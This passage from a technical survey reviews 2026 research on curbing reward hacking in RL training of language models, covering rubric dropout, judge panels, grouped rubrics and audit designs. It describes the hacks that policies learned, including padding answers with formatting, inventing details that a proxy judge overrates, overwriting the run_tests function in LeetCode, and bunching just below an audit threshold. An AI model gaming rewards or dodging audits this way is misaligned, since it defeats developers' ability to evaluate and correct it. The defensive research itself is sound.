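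Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives one point each for the correct dose, the main interaction, the warning signs, good organization and clear language. A plain answer earns only the point for clear language. A bulleted answer puts the same content in a list and also earns the point for organization. A thorough answer earns the points for clear language, the dose, the interaction and the warning signs. With *f* at 40 percent, the program drops two of the five criteria.

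| Criteria dropped | Plain answer | Bulleted answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full rubric) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Organization, clear language | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dose, clear language | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Dose, interaction | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average over all ten possible draws | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Bullets earn nothing in some draws and as much as two facts in others. On average, each answer gets the same reward as under the full rubric, as the averaging argument for random judges would predict. Dropout therefore doesn't lower the average reward for bullets. They earn a reward in only six draws out of ten, but it is larger each time than under the full rubric.

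### What happened in the training runs

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria for medical prompts and 27 for science prompts. The training judge and a stronger gold judge both graded the policies' answers to 1,000 medical prompts from the hard part of HealthBench and 368 science prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

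Without dropout, the largest policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72 percent. On science, its gold score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600. The table gives gold scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Task | Policy size | Peak gold score, no dropout | Late gold score, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
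|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs had a higher late gold score than the run without dropout, and the twelfth tied. The largest improvement was 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Peak scores differed by less than 1 point on medical questions and by at most 3.3 on science, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. Without dropout, the largest policy's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak. It fell 18.0 points with 30 percent dropped and 16.4 with 50 percent.

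The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern because nearly every condition was run only once. The exception was the 4B policy on medical questions with half the criteria dropped, which was run twice. The first run's late score was 26.2, which is the source of the 3-point improvement. The second run scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout.

Two identical runs thus differed by as much as dropout's largest medical benefit, which also makes it hard to choose *f*. For the 8B policy on medical questions, the late gold scores were 28.7, 29.2, 28.5 and 30.1 with 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the criteria dropped. The run with 60 percent dropped scored 27.7, below the 28.2 without dropout. It ended early, so its average leaves out the last steps, when scores tend to be lowest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining 40 percent of the criteria no longer cover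 everything that makes an answer good.

The gold judge's marks do show a change in what the policies wrote. At step 600, the training judge passed the largest medical policy on about 87 percent of the criteria, with or without dropout. The gold judge also passed more of those criteria when the policy had trained with dropout, and its overall pass rate was 52.3 percent, compared with 48.7 percent without dropout. The biggest difference was on criteria about the patient's context, where the rate was 44 percent with dropout and 31 percent without. On science, answers from late in training without dropout consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

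Dropout could just slow a policy's learning, so that the same reward hacking appears later. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared policies at the point where the training judge gave them the same amount of undeserved credit. When 40 percent of medical criteria had received undeserved credit, the policy trained with half the criteria dropped had a gold score of 31.3 percent, compared with 28.5 percent without dropout. The advantage also persisted when they extended the largest policies' training to two passes through the data. These results suggest that dropout improves the trade-off between gold score and undeserved credit as well as delaying reward hacking, but they again come from single runs.

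A developer with a gold judge can simply stop the ordinary run at its peak. In every row of the table, this would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout, even after allowing for some luck in the peak score, which is the highest of many noisy scores. Dropout is more useful to developers who can't measure the peak or who need to keep training beyond it.

### Why dropping criteria might help

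If dropout leaves average rewards unchanged, its benefit must come from something else. The explanation that Yang and colleagues offer is noise. They first write a response's advantage as a sum of contributions, one from each criterion:

contribution = weight × (1 if the response satisfies the criterion, otherwise 0, minus the share of the group that satisfies it)

If the program drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, and doesn't divide by the kept weight or the standard deviation, the average advantage is 1 − *f* times the advantage under the full rubric, as explained earlier. The draws also add noise:

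variance of the advantage = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 3 points spread equally over three criteria. With half the criteria dropped at random, both have an average advantage of 1.5. The variance of that advantage is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for the first response and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. Noisy updates tend to make slower progress, so dropout may slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it slows the learning of an improvement that satisfies several.

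Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. The sweep over *f* gives it only weak support. The factor f × (1 − f) is largest at 50 percent, where the late score was best. But the factor is equal at 40 and 60 percent, and only the run with 60 percent dropped did worse than no dropout. A useful control would keep the full rubric and add random noise of the same size to the rewards.

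The formula also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may be another explanation. If the bulleted answer from the drug example is grouped with three plain answers, its advantage under the full rubric is +1.73. With dropout, its advantage is still +1.73 in the six draws out of ten that keep the organization criterion, because the division cancels the size of the lead. It is zero in the other four, so the average falls to +1.04.

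Now suppose the thorough answer is in a group with three plain ones. It scores higher on three criteria, and dropping two always leaves at least one of them, so its advantage is +1.73 in every draw. Dropout therefore weakens the incentive to use bullets by 40 percent without weakening the incentive to add substance.

This calculation assumes that the responses differ in no other way. If they also differ on many other criteria, those differences make up most of the standard deviation and the effect shrinks. However, late in the 8B runs the training judge gave the policies about 95 to 98 percent of the available points, so responses to the same prompt probably differed on few criteria.

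### When several criteria reward the same thing

Sampling criteria is as unlikely to remove the reward for a trick that satisfies several of them as it is to remove a thorough answer's lead. Such tricks are easy to find because real rubrics often contain redundant criteria. One of the training rubrics has 16 criteria for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an injury of young children. Three of them require the same fact, that the injury becomes rare after about age five, and one of those three also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit."

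If *r* criteria repeat the same requirement and the program drops each independently with probability *f*, it removes the requirement completely with probability *f*^*r*. With three such criteria and an *f* of 50 percent, that probability is 12.5 percent, or 10 percent if the program instead drops exactly eight of the 16 criteria. In the remaining draws, at least one copy still rewards the same behavior.

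Block dropout groups similar criteria before training and drops each group as a unit, so a whole requirement disappears with probability *f*, set here to 50 percent. Yang and colleagues grouped the criteria automatically by comparing their wording and split any group that grew too large. In a check on saved science answers, dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20 percent of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping whole groups would remove about 30 percent.

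With half the rubric dropped, block dropout produced late gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout did across both tasks and all three policy sizes. It also reduced undeserved credit in all six comparisons. But the 2.8-point difference comes from the second pair of runs with the 4B medical policy. In the first pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

### Reweighting and scheduling criteria

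A developer could instead give more weight to the criteria that best separate good responses from bad ones. POW3R, another 2026 method, does this by increasing a criterion's weight when responses in the same group score differently on it. In the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, its late gold score was 27.0, lower than with dropout or the unmodified rubric, and it gave the most undeserved credit.

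This may be because POW3R reinforces a hack as it spreads. When only some responses in a group use bullets, the organization criterion separates them well, so POW3R increases the reward for bullets just as the policy is learning to use them. Yang and colleagues tested a slightly simplified version of POW3R, and omitting the original's smoothing over time may have hurt its performance.

POW3R did better in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026). Averaged over four datasets, policies trained with POW3R satisfied 0.9 percentage points more of the criteria than policies trained with ordinary GRPO. The judge was GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than GPT-4o mini and probably harder to fool. Concentrating the reward on informative criteria makes more sense when the judge marks them correctly.

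Yazdani and colleagues also found a drawback to random selection. Their judge marks each criterion in a separate call, so leaving out half the rubric halves the number of calls. GRPO policies trained with a random half scored 2.3 points lower on criteria satisfied than those trained with full judging. Another method was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. It chose the criteria expected to reveal most about the quality of the current responses, and also changed how the reward combined them. The study didn't check for undeserved credit, so these results show the effect of losing information through random selection, but not whether random selection prevents hacking.

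*DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses a form of dropout that is not random. It writes new criteria for each task at every step and removes criteria that nearly every response passes. Removing these has little effect on GRPO's comparisons between responses, whereas random rubric dropout sometimes removes criteria that distinguish the responses.

Criteria can also change on a fixed schedule instead of at random. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) started with one criterion for short stories and added another every 100 steps, always giving the newest half the total weight. They chose 100 steps because policies trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100.

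Their experiments with a 4B Qwen policy included a random-dropout run, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the untrained model's on two writing benchmarks. All three versions gave each story an absolute score.

| Criteria used in training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric at every step | 57.5% | 61.1% |
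| Random dropout | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| New criterion every 100 steps | 55.7% | 61.4% |

Dropout was best on one benchmark and worst on the other, Creative Writing v3. The second result may be mostly noise, because the full method's win rate on that benchmark ranged from 51 to 72 percent when the researchers changed only the order of the criteria. The full method has the judge compare stories in pairs, which mattered more for fiction than the schedule did. On FictionBench, paired comparisons with a fixed rubric had a win rate of 69.6 percent, and adding the schedule raised it to 73.9 percent.

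Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If that division is why dropout discourages single-criterion tricks, dropout should help less in their experiment, though the different task could also explain the mixed result.

### Random judges and judge prompts

Dropping criteria can't correct a judge that is too lenient on all of them, but changing the judge might, if the judges are lenient in different ways. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a toolkit whose random judge prompts change only the judge's instructions. If the judge scores responses separately, two answers to the same question can be scored under different instructions, which adds noise to the comparison. The toolkit can also have the judge rank all the answers in one call, so that they share a prompt.

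The main experiment by Lyngkhoi and colleagues measured how much training improved a legal search agent, but did not test whether changing the prompts helped. Repeated votes from one model share most of their errors, so rewording the model's instructions probably changes its biases less than switching to another model would.

No published experiment appears to have compared training the same policy against one judge, a rotating judge and a full panel using the same number of judge calls. Such a test would have to give the panel fewer responses to score, because a two-judge panel needs twice as many calls per response as one judge or a rotation.

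The closest experiment is in *Judging the Judges*, where Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen policy on medical rubrics with five different judges and with two panels of two judges. The table shows some of the resulting HealthBench scores.

| Judge or panel used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
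| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed responses removed | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disputed responses removed | 0.364 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did better than Gemini alone but worse than DeepSeek alone. Picking one of the two at random for each score would give the same reward on average, with more noise and half the calls, so it probably wouldn't have beaten DeepSeek either.

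The panels beat their best member only when the program removed responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5 percent of the total for Gemini and DeepSeek. It gave each of these the average reward of the rest of its group, so the response had no advantage and didn't affect the update. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a hack that fools only one judge. A random draw can't replace this rule, just as it can't replace the minimum score or the penalty for disagreement. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could also discard cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

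The benefit is sensitive to the disagreement threshold. On a subset of HealthBench, removing 5 percent of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2 percent lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9 percent lowered it to 0.301. Much of this variation may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why removing fewer responses should be so harmful. GPT-4o mini also marked the HealthBench answers, but the best panel still ranked first when a judge from another model family marked them. On a set of science questions with known answers, that panel's lead over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

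The judges also all rewarded long answers. The untrained policy's answers averaged about 1,600 characters, and training against any one of the four judges for which lengths are reported raised the average to between 3,000 and 4,700. Rotating among them would presumably have lengthened the answers too. With GPT-4o mini as the only judge, a length penalty cut the average to about 1,800 characters while the score rose slightly.

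The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that three training judges, including a 32B model and a frontier model, produced policies of similar quality when the rubrics and other settings stayed the same. In such a case, rotating the judges would improve little.

### Changing how the criteria combine

Every method so far lets points for one criterion make up for missing another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this is the main fault in medical rubrics. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about whether to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to write. After training on an ordinary rubric, a policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case.

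The proposed remedy, a protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. The judge gives credit for a group only if the response satisfies every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

The value of satisfying one criterion then depends on the others in its group. Suppose a group has three criteria, each worth one point on an ordinary rubric. When they are grouped, satisfying one earns three points if the response also satisfies the other two, and nothing otherwise. If the response has an independent 20 percent chance of satisfying each of the other two, the average gain is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points. At 90 percent, it is 2.43 points. The policy therefore gains little from satisfying easy criteria scattered across groups,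 and much more from completing a group that is nearly finished.

The experiments measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three runs with a 4B policy.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
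|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric, points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary rubric, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Most of the improvement in appropriateness came from combining the criteria differently. Grouping the criteria without rewording them achieved 8.9 of the 10.8 points that the full method gained over the ordinary rubric. On science questions, the same change gained only 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method.

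Protocol-level rubrics don't stop the decline either. The trained policy's answers are far less appropriate than the untrained policy's, because the groups' scores are still added together and extra material can earn points. Its answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters.

These results also make the dropout experiment harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues' gold score on medical questions comes from a stronger judge applying HealthBench's detailed criteria, so it is closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. That judge catches false credit, but it can still reward an answer that satisfies many criteria and makes the important decision hard to find. Dropout might therefore have raised the gold score without making the answers more appropriate.

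*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions rubric dropout but doesn't compare it with all-or-nothing groups. Dropout makes individual criteria less dependable as targets, while all-or-nothing groups make it harder for easy criteria to compensate for hard ones. A developer could combine the methods by dropping whole groups at random. But with only two to five groups in a rubric, each draw could remove the criteria for much of what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues suspect the same problem when 60 percent of the criteria are missing.

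## Random audits during training

Dropping criteria and switching judges change how an evaluator scores a response, but they can't correct an error that every version of the evaluator makes. Audits can catch such errors because the program checks some responses with a better evaluator that takes more resources, then lowers the reward of any hack it finds.

Analyzing the weaker check's scores more closely can't replace the better check. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automated check accepts or rejects each response. As with a panel whose judges share an error, the scores alone can't show which accepted responses are hacks. For the same reason, no correction based only on the training records can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct responses.

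A developer designing an audit has to decide which responses to check and what reward to give a hack that is caught. Experiments published in September and October 2026 differed in these choices, and their results on random audits seem to conflict. In one, random audits improved answers about as much per audit as targeted ones. In another, random audits left between a third and more than half of all responses hacked.

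### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues added audits to the runs in which a small Qwen policy had learned to invent details for a Qwen reward model. Under the tax-style scheme introduced earlier, an audited response received

reward = gold reward − fine × max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − tolerance)

The tolerance was set to cover nine in ten responses from the starting models, so the penalty applied only when the proxy overrated a response by an unusually large amount.

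Three settings paired audit probabilities of 2, 5 and 20 percent with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per point of excess, so the expected fine was 1 per point in each. The researchers chose this level after short pilot runs. An expected fine of 0.1 had closed only 17 percent of the gap in unearned reward between training without audits and training on gold reward alone, while an expected fine of 1 closed 44 percent.

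Becker's theory predicts that the three settings will deter a risk-neutral policy about equally. The table includes the average reward for the hack from the earlier example, which the proxy scores at 2.0 although it deserves 0.5. The tolerance is 0.5. An honest response in that example gets 1.2, which is more than the hack earns on average in any of the three settings.

| Audit probability | Fine per point | Average reward for the example hack | Win rate after training | Proxy gain without gold backing |
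|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 2.00 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.97 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.93 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.70 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | None | 1.93 | 68.0% | 37% |

The win rate is how often two judge models preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 300 prompts, averaged over three runs. Wang, Du and colleagues used it as their main measure because training had used the gold reward, which was therefore no longer a neutral test.

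Frequent mild audits produced better answers than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5) for each tenfold increase in audit probability. Rare severe audits halved the unbacked share of the proxy gain but hardly improved the answers. With these audits, gold reward ended close to its level without audits, so the policy mostly just gave up proxy reward.

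Nearly all the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 percent. Raising it further to 20 percent took four times as many audits and added half a point, less than the variation among the three runs at 5 percent. The experiment therefore supports avoiding very rare audits more strongly than it supports using very frequent ones.

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rare, enormous fines dominating individual updates. Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could improve answers without deterring reward hacking. The last row of the table shows a control for this, which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward in 5 percent of cases and charged no fine. That raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding the fine raised it by another 2.9, so the fine probably accounts for most of the improvement at this audit rate. They didn't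 run the same control at 20 percent, where four times as many responses received gold reward.

Two remedies that needed fewer resources than audits did worse than training without audits. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4 percent. Taking the minimum score from two proxies of different model families lowered it to 61.4 percent, and answers grew from about 420 tokens to 730.

### Auditing where two proxies disagree

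The same researchers also tried auditing suspicious responses instead of random ones. They audited every response whose score from the Qwen proxy exceeded its score from another model family's proxy by more than a fixed threshold. The threshold would have selected 5 percent of the starting policy's responses, and the fine was again 20.

Targeted audits produced a win rate of 73.1 percent, the highest of any partial audit. This was about 2 points higher than with random audits at 5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two proxies disagreed more often as the policy changed, so the share of audited responses rose to 8.2 percent, more than planned. Per thousand audits, the targeted and random designs both raised the win rate by a little under 0.3 points.

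That equality depends on the choice of random design. By the same calculation, random audits at 20 percent gained less than 0.1 points per thousand, and they used 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted design for a lower win rate. Since each additional audit adds less, a fairer comparison would be with random audits at 8.2 percent, which the researchers didn't run. Random audits do have a practical advantage, because the number of audits stays fixed while the policy changes.

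A policy can also exploit a fixed threshold, because a response slightly above it is always audited while one slightly below keeps its full proxy reward. Economists detect similar behavior, which they call bunching, by looking for an unusually large number of firms that report sales just below the level at which enforcement becomes stricter.

Wang, Du and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the policy's disagreement scores and counted how many responses fell just below the threshold. There were 3.7 percent more than the curve predicted. In a run with random audits, where the threshold had no effect on rewards, the excess was 0.1 percent. The interval for the difference is −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. If the policy did avoid crossing the threshold, the effect was slight, because the policy triggered more audits over time.

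### Why a hack with few passing siblings gains most

Li and colleagues studied a hack that is easier to recognize, in which the model replaces the run_tests function in a LeetCode environment. *Steering RL Training*, which describes this environment, reports that Qwen3-4B learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. Li and colleagues started from a checkpoint at step 80, when 24 percent of responses were hacks, and trained for 40 more steps with different kinds of audit.

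A response that passed the cheap check got 3.5 points, and one that compiled but failed got 0.5. GRPO compared 16 responses to each problem and divided by the group's standard deviation. If *k* of the *K* responses in a group pass and the rest get the same failure reward, each pass receives

advantage = √((K − 1) × (K − k) ÷ (K × k))

In a group of 16 responses, this is 3.75 for a single pass, 1.68 for each of four passes and 0.56 for each of twelve. A hack that is the only pass in its group is therefore reinforced most strongly. Checking every pass in that group takes one run of the expensive check, compared with twelve runs for a group with twelve passes.

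Low-pass budgeted audits use this fact. At each step, the program sorts the groups by their number of passes and checks every pass in the lowest groups first, until it has checked a third of all the passes in the batch. The selection is random only when groups tie or when the next group has more passes than the remaining budget allows. The program then audits that group with a probability that keeps the average number of checks within budget.

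Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on hacks of any design that audits whole groups, chooses them only by pass count and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a high-pass group than in a low-pass one. It covers only a single update, so training runs are still needed to test whether a better update leads to less hacking.

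### Removing the push or reversing it

An audit can fail to discourage hacking if it gives caught hacks the obvious reward, which is what an ordinary failure gets, here 0.5 points. Suppose a group has four hacks and twelve failures. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the audit catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every response has the same reward and every advantage is zero. The group then doesn't train the policy to hack or to stop hacking, and hacks in unaudited groups still get positive advantages.

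The reflected penalty places a caught hack as far below a failure as it had been above one:

reward for a caught hack = 2 × failure reward − pass reward

In LeetCode this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. Each hack in the example then gets −1.68 and each failure gets +0.56, the exact opposite of the original update. Because of the division by the standard deviation, any reward below 0.5 would reverse the signs in this group. A penalty of −0.25 also stopped hacking in the one run that used it. A discount that leaves a caught hack's reward above 0.5 would still reinforce the hack.

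The table shows the share of responses that were hacks in the last ten steps. Ranges cover several runs.

| Responses checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| 8 lowest-pass groups per step | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 8 lowest-pass groups per step | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| A third of passes, random responses | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
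| A third of passes, random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third of passes, lowest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0–0.16% |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0% |

When caught hacks received a reward of 0.5, auditing the groups with the lowest pass rates was no better than auditing random groups. Auditing the same number of low-pass groups nearly ended hacking when the reward for caught hacks was −2.5.

Checking every pass with a reward of 0.5 didn't reliably stop responses from defining their own run_tests function, partly because a response can do that and also solve the problem. Such a response passes the audit and keeps its full reward, which reinforces the habit. In the worst of three runs, 43 percent of responses late in training still defined their own tests. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12 percent did, although the penalty applied only to responses that failed the real tests.

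Low-pass audits ended hacking within about ten steps in all three runs and used about half as many resource-intensive checks as the random designs. The number of checks allowed was a share of the passes, so it fell as hacks disappeared. On new problems, policies trained with random group audits hacked 49 to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.3 percent for policies trained with low-pass audits. Both kinds of policies solved about the same share of problems without hacking.

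### What random order leaves behind

In the earlier example of a lone hack in a group of eight, GRPO kept reinforcing the hack unless the program audited at least half of such responses. The same threshold helps explain why random audits with the reflected penalty failed. If all the passes in a group are hacks and the program audits the group with probability *p*, then

average push = (1 − 2p) × push without audits

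At one third, random audits leave a third of the original push in place.

Low-pass audits can make the hacks' total advantage negative with the same average number of checks. Suppose four groups of 16 contain 1, 2, 3 and 12 hacks and no correct answers. The budget allows six checks on average, a third of the 18 passes. The table shows the sum of the hacks' advantages in each group.

| Hacks in the group | No audits | Each group audited with probability 1/3 | Lowest-pass groups first |
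|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | +1.25 | −3.75 |
| 2 | +5.12 | +1.71 | −5.12 |
| 3 | +6.05 | +2.02 | −6.05 |
| 12 | +6.71 | +2.24 | +6.71 |
| Total | +21.63 | +7.21 | −8.21 |

Real groups also contain correct answers, so Li and colleagues calculated the total on about 1,000 prompts at each run's starting point. If the total was negative, training should suppress hacking, and if it was positive, hacking should persist. These predictions were correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had been recorded in advance.

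The sign of the total was more informative than its size. An adaptive rule that audited only part of each group produced a more negative total than low-pass audits did, but it ended with 48 percent hacking, compared with 31 percent for low-pass audits.

The effect of low-pass audits also depended on the budget. They suppressed hacking when they covered 20 percent of passes but not 10 percent, which left hack rates of 40 and 45 percent in two runs. At the 10 percent budget, a harsher penalty of −11.5 worked for about 15 steps before hacking returned. In one run, the program instead multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, which reduced hacking to 0.04 percent. The multiplication was more effective because it came after GRPO's division, which cancels most of a harsher penalty.

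### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards alone and use audits to adjust the update itself. From the hacks that audits find, the program estimates which change to the model's parameters would make hacks more common, and it moves the parameters the other way. This can also suppress correct responses, because hacks and correct responses have features in common, such as the required format. Projected audit correction avoids this by removing the part that would change how often the cheap check accepts a response:

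correction = −strength × (h − (g·h ÷ g·g) × g)

Here *g* is the direction of change that increases acceptance fastest, *h* is the direction that increases hacks fastest, and the dot product measures how much two directions overlap. With two parameters, *g* might be (1, 0) and *h* might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing the overlap with *g* from *h* leaves (0, 0.8), so the correction changes only the second parameter.

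Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the correction lowers the share of hacks by one percentage point without changing the acceptance rate, it raises the share of correct responses by one percentage point. This is exact only for very small updates and assumes that the routine check never rejects a correct response.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to convert six digits into twelve by following a table. The basic check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but an error in the others, so copying the hint was a hack. They trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses and audited each accepted response with a set probability. The results in the table are averages over five runs on test prompts.

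| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

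Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing them all and cut the number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The projection made no clear difference to the final result, but it helped earlier. After five rounds with full audits, correctness was 85 percent with the projection and 66 percent without it.

Fewer audits may have done so little harm partly because the program scaled every correction to be at least as large as GRPO's own step. Whenever an audit found a usable hack, the correction could therefore compete with the reward for hacking, even if the program had checked only a few responses.

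Random selection also meant that any hack could eventually be audited. In a simpler simulation without a language model, Moya and colleagues audited the same fixed set of responses throughout training. Hacking remained common when the set contained only a small share of the hacks, and came close to zero only as the set covered more of them. This supports redrawing the sample at each step, although the two experiments differ too much to compare fixed and random sets directly.

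Projected correction did much worse when Li and colleagues adapted it for Countdown-Code, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and usually hacks by changing the target. With random audits of 28 percent of passes, it ended with a hack rate of 65 percent, compared with 15 percent without the projection and 0.1 percent for low-pass audits. Li and colleagues had changed how the method measured the overlap between directions because the original version ruined the policy within one step, and Moya and colleagues' guarantees don't cover that change. Li and colleagues also trained the whole model, while Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added parameters. No one has tested which of these differences caused the failure.

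### Why the experiments disagree about random audits

The two October experiments compared random audits with different kinds of targeting, and they also differed in almost every other respect.

| | Wang, Du and colleagues | Li and colleagues, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | Style and invented details that the proxy overrates by varying amounts | Replacing the tests, which earns full reward |
| Hacking at the start | Policy had not yet trained against the proxy | 24% of responses |
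| Random audits | 2, 5 or 20% of all responses | A third of passes, or about a quarter of all responses |
| Penalty | 5 to 50 per point beyond the tolerance | Fixed reward of −2.5 |
| Division by the standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Targeting rule | Two proxies disagree | Few responses in the group pass |
| Measure of success | Judges prefer the trained policy's answers | Hacks disappear |

The difference in budget can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the random audits that failed in LeetCode covered a larger share of responses than any random audits in the other experiment.

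The strength of the penalty is a better explanation. Wang, Du and colleagues increased the penalty as audits became rarer and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so even a 5 percent audit rate could make a hack unprofitable on average. In LeetCode, a caught hack received the same reward whatever the audit rate, and with random audits at a rate of one third, training still favored hacking on average.

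LeetCode runs support this explanation. Li and colleagues also tried random group audits in which they divided the change in each audited group's advantages by the probability of the audit. Late hacking was at most 3.4 percent in three runs at the usual budget, and 0.8 percent in one run at a budget of 10 percent. Random group audits can therefore work if the correction is strong enough to make up for the groups they miss, though the correction makes updates noisier.

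Raising the penalty had less consistent results. With a penalty of −11.5 and random audits of 40 percent of individual passes, hacking nearly disappeared in one run but rose to 14 percent in another. Auditing whole groups at the same rate and penalty did worse in both runs. When an audit catches one hack in a group, the large penalty increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of the uncaught hacks in the same group. Random group audits don't change the advantages in unaudited groups.

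Some evidence suggests that when audits begin also matters. At a budget of 20 percent, low-pass audits nearly ended hacking when they began at step 80, but in a pilot that began at step 120, the late hack rate was 31 percent. As hacks spread, more of them appear in groups where most responses pass, which low-pass audits reach last. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, training without audits kept improving correctness when a tenth of accepted responses were hacks, but reduced it from the start when half were. Random audits might therefore do better in LeetCode if they began before the policy discovered the hack, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

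How the kind of hack affects the results is also untested. When a proxy overrates responses by varying amounts, an audit can reward the answers in a group that are slightly more honest, even if none is fully honest. But a response either replaces the tests or doesn't, and on a hard problem the group may contain no correct answer to reward instead. An experiment could separate the effect of the kind of hack from that of the penalty by using the same proportional penalty in both settings.

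The targeting rules also used different information. Comparing two proxies can't reveal a hack that fools both, so the targeted audits may have been a weak baseline for judging random ones. A low-pass rule needs a check that responses either pass or fail, and a reward model with continuous scores doesn't provide one. The nearest equivalent would be to audit the responses with the largest advantages, which neither team tried.

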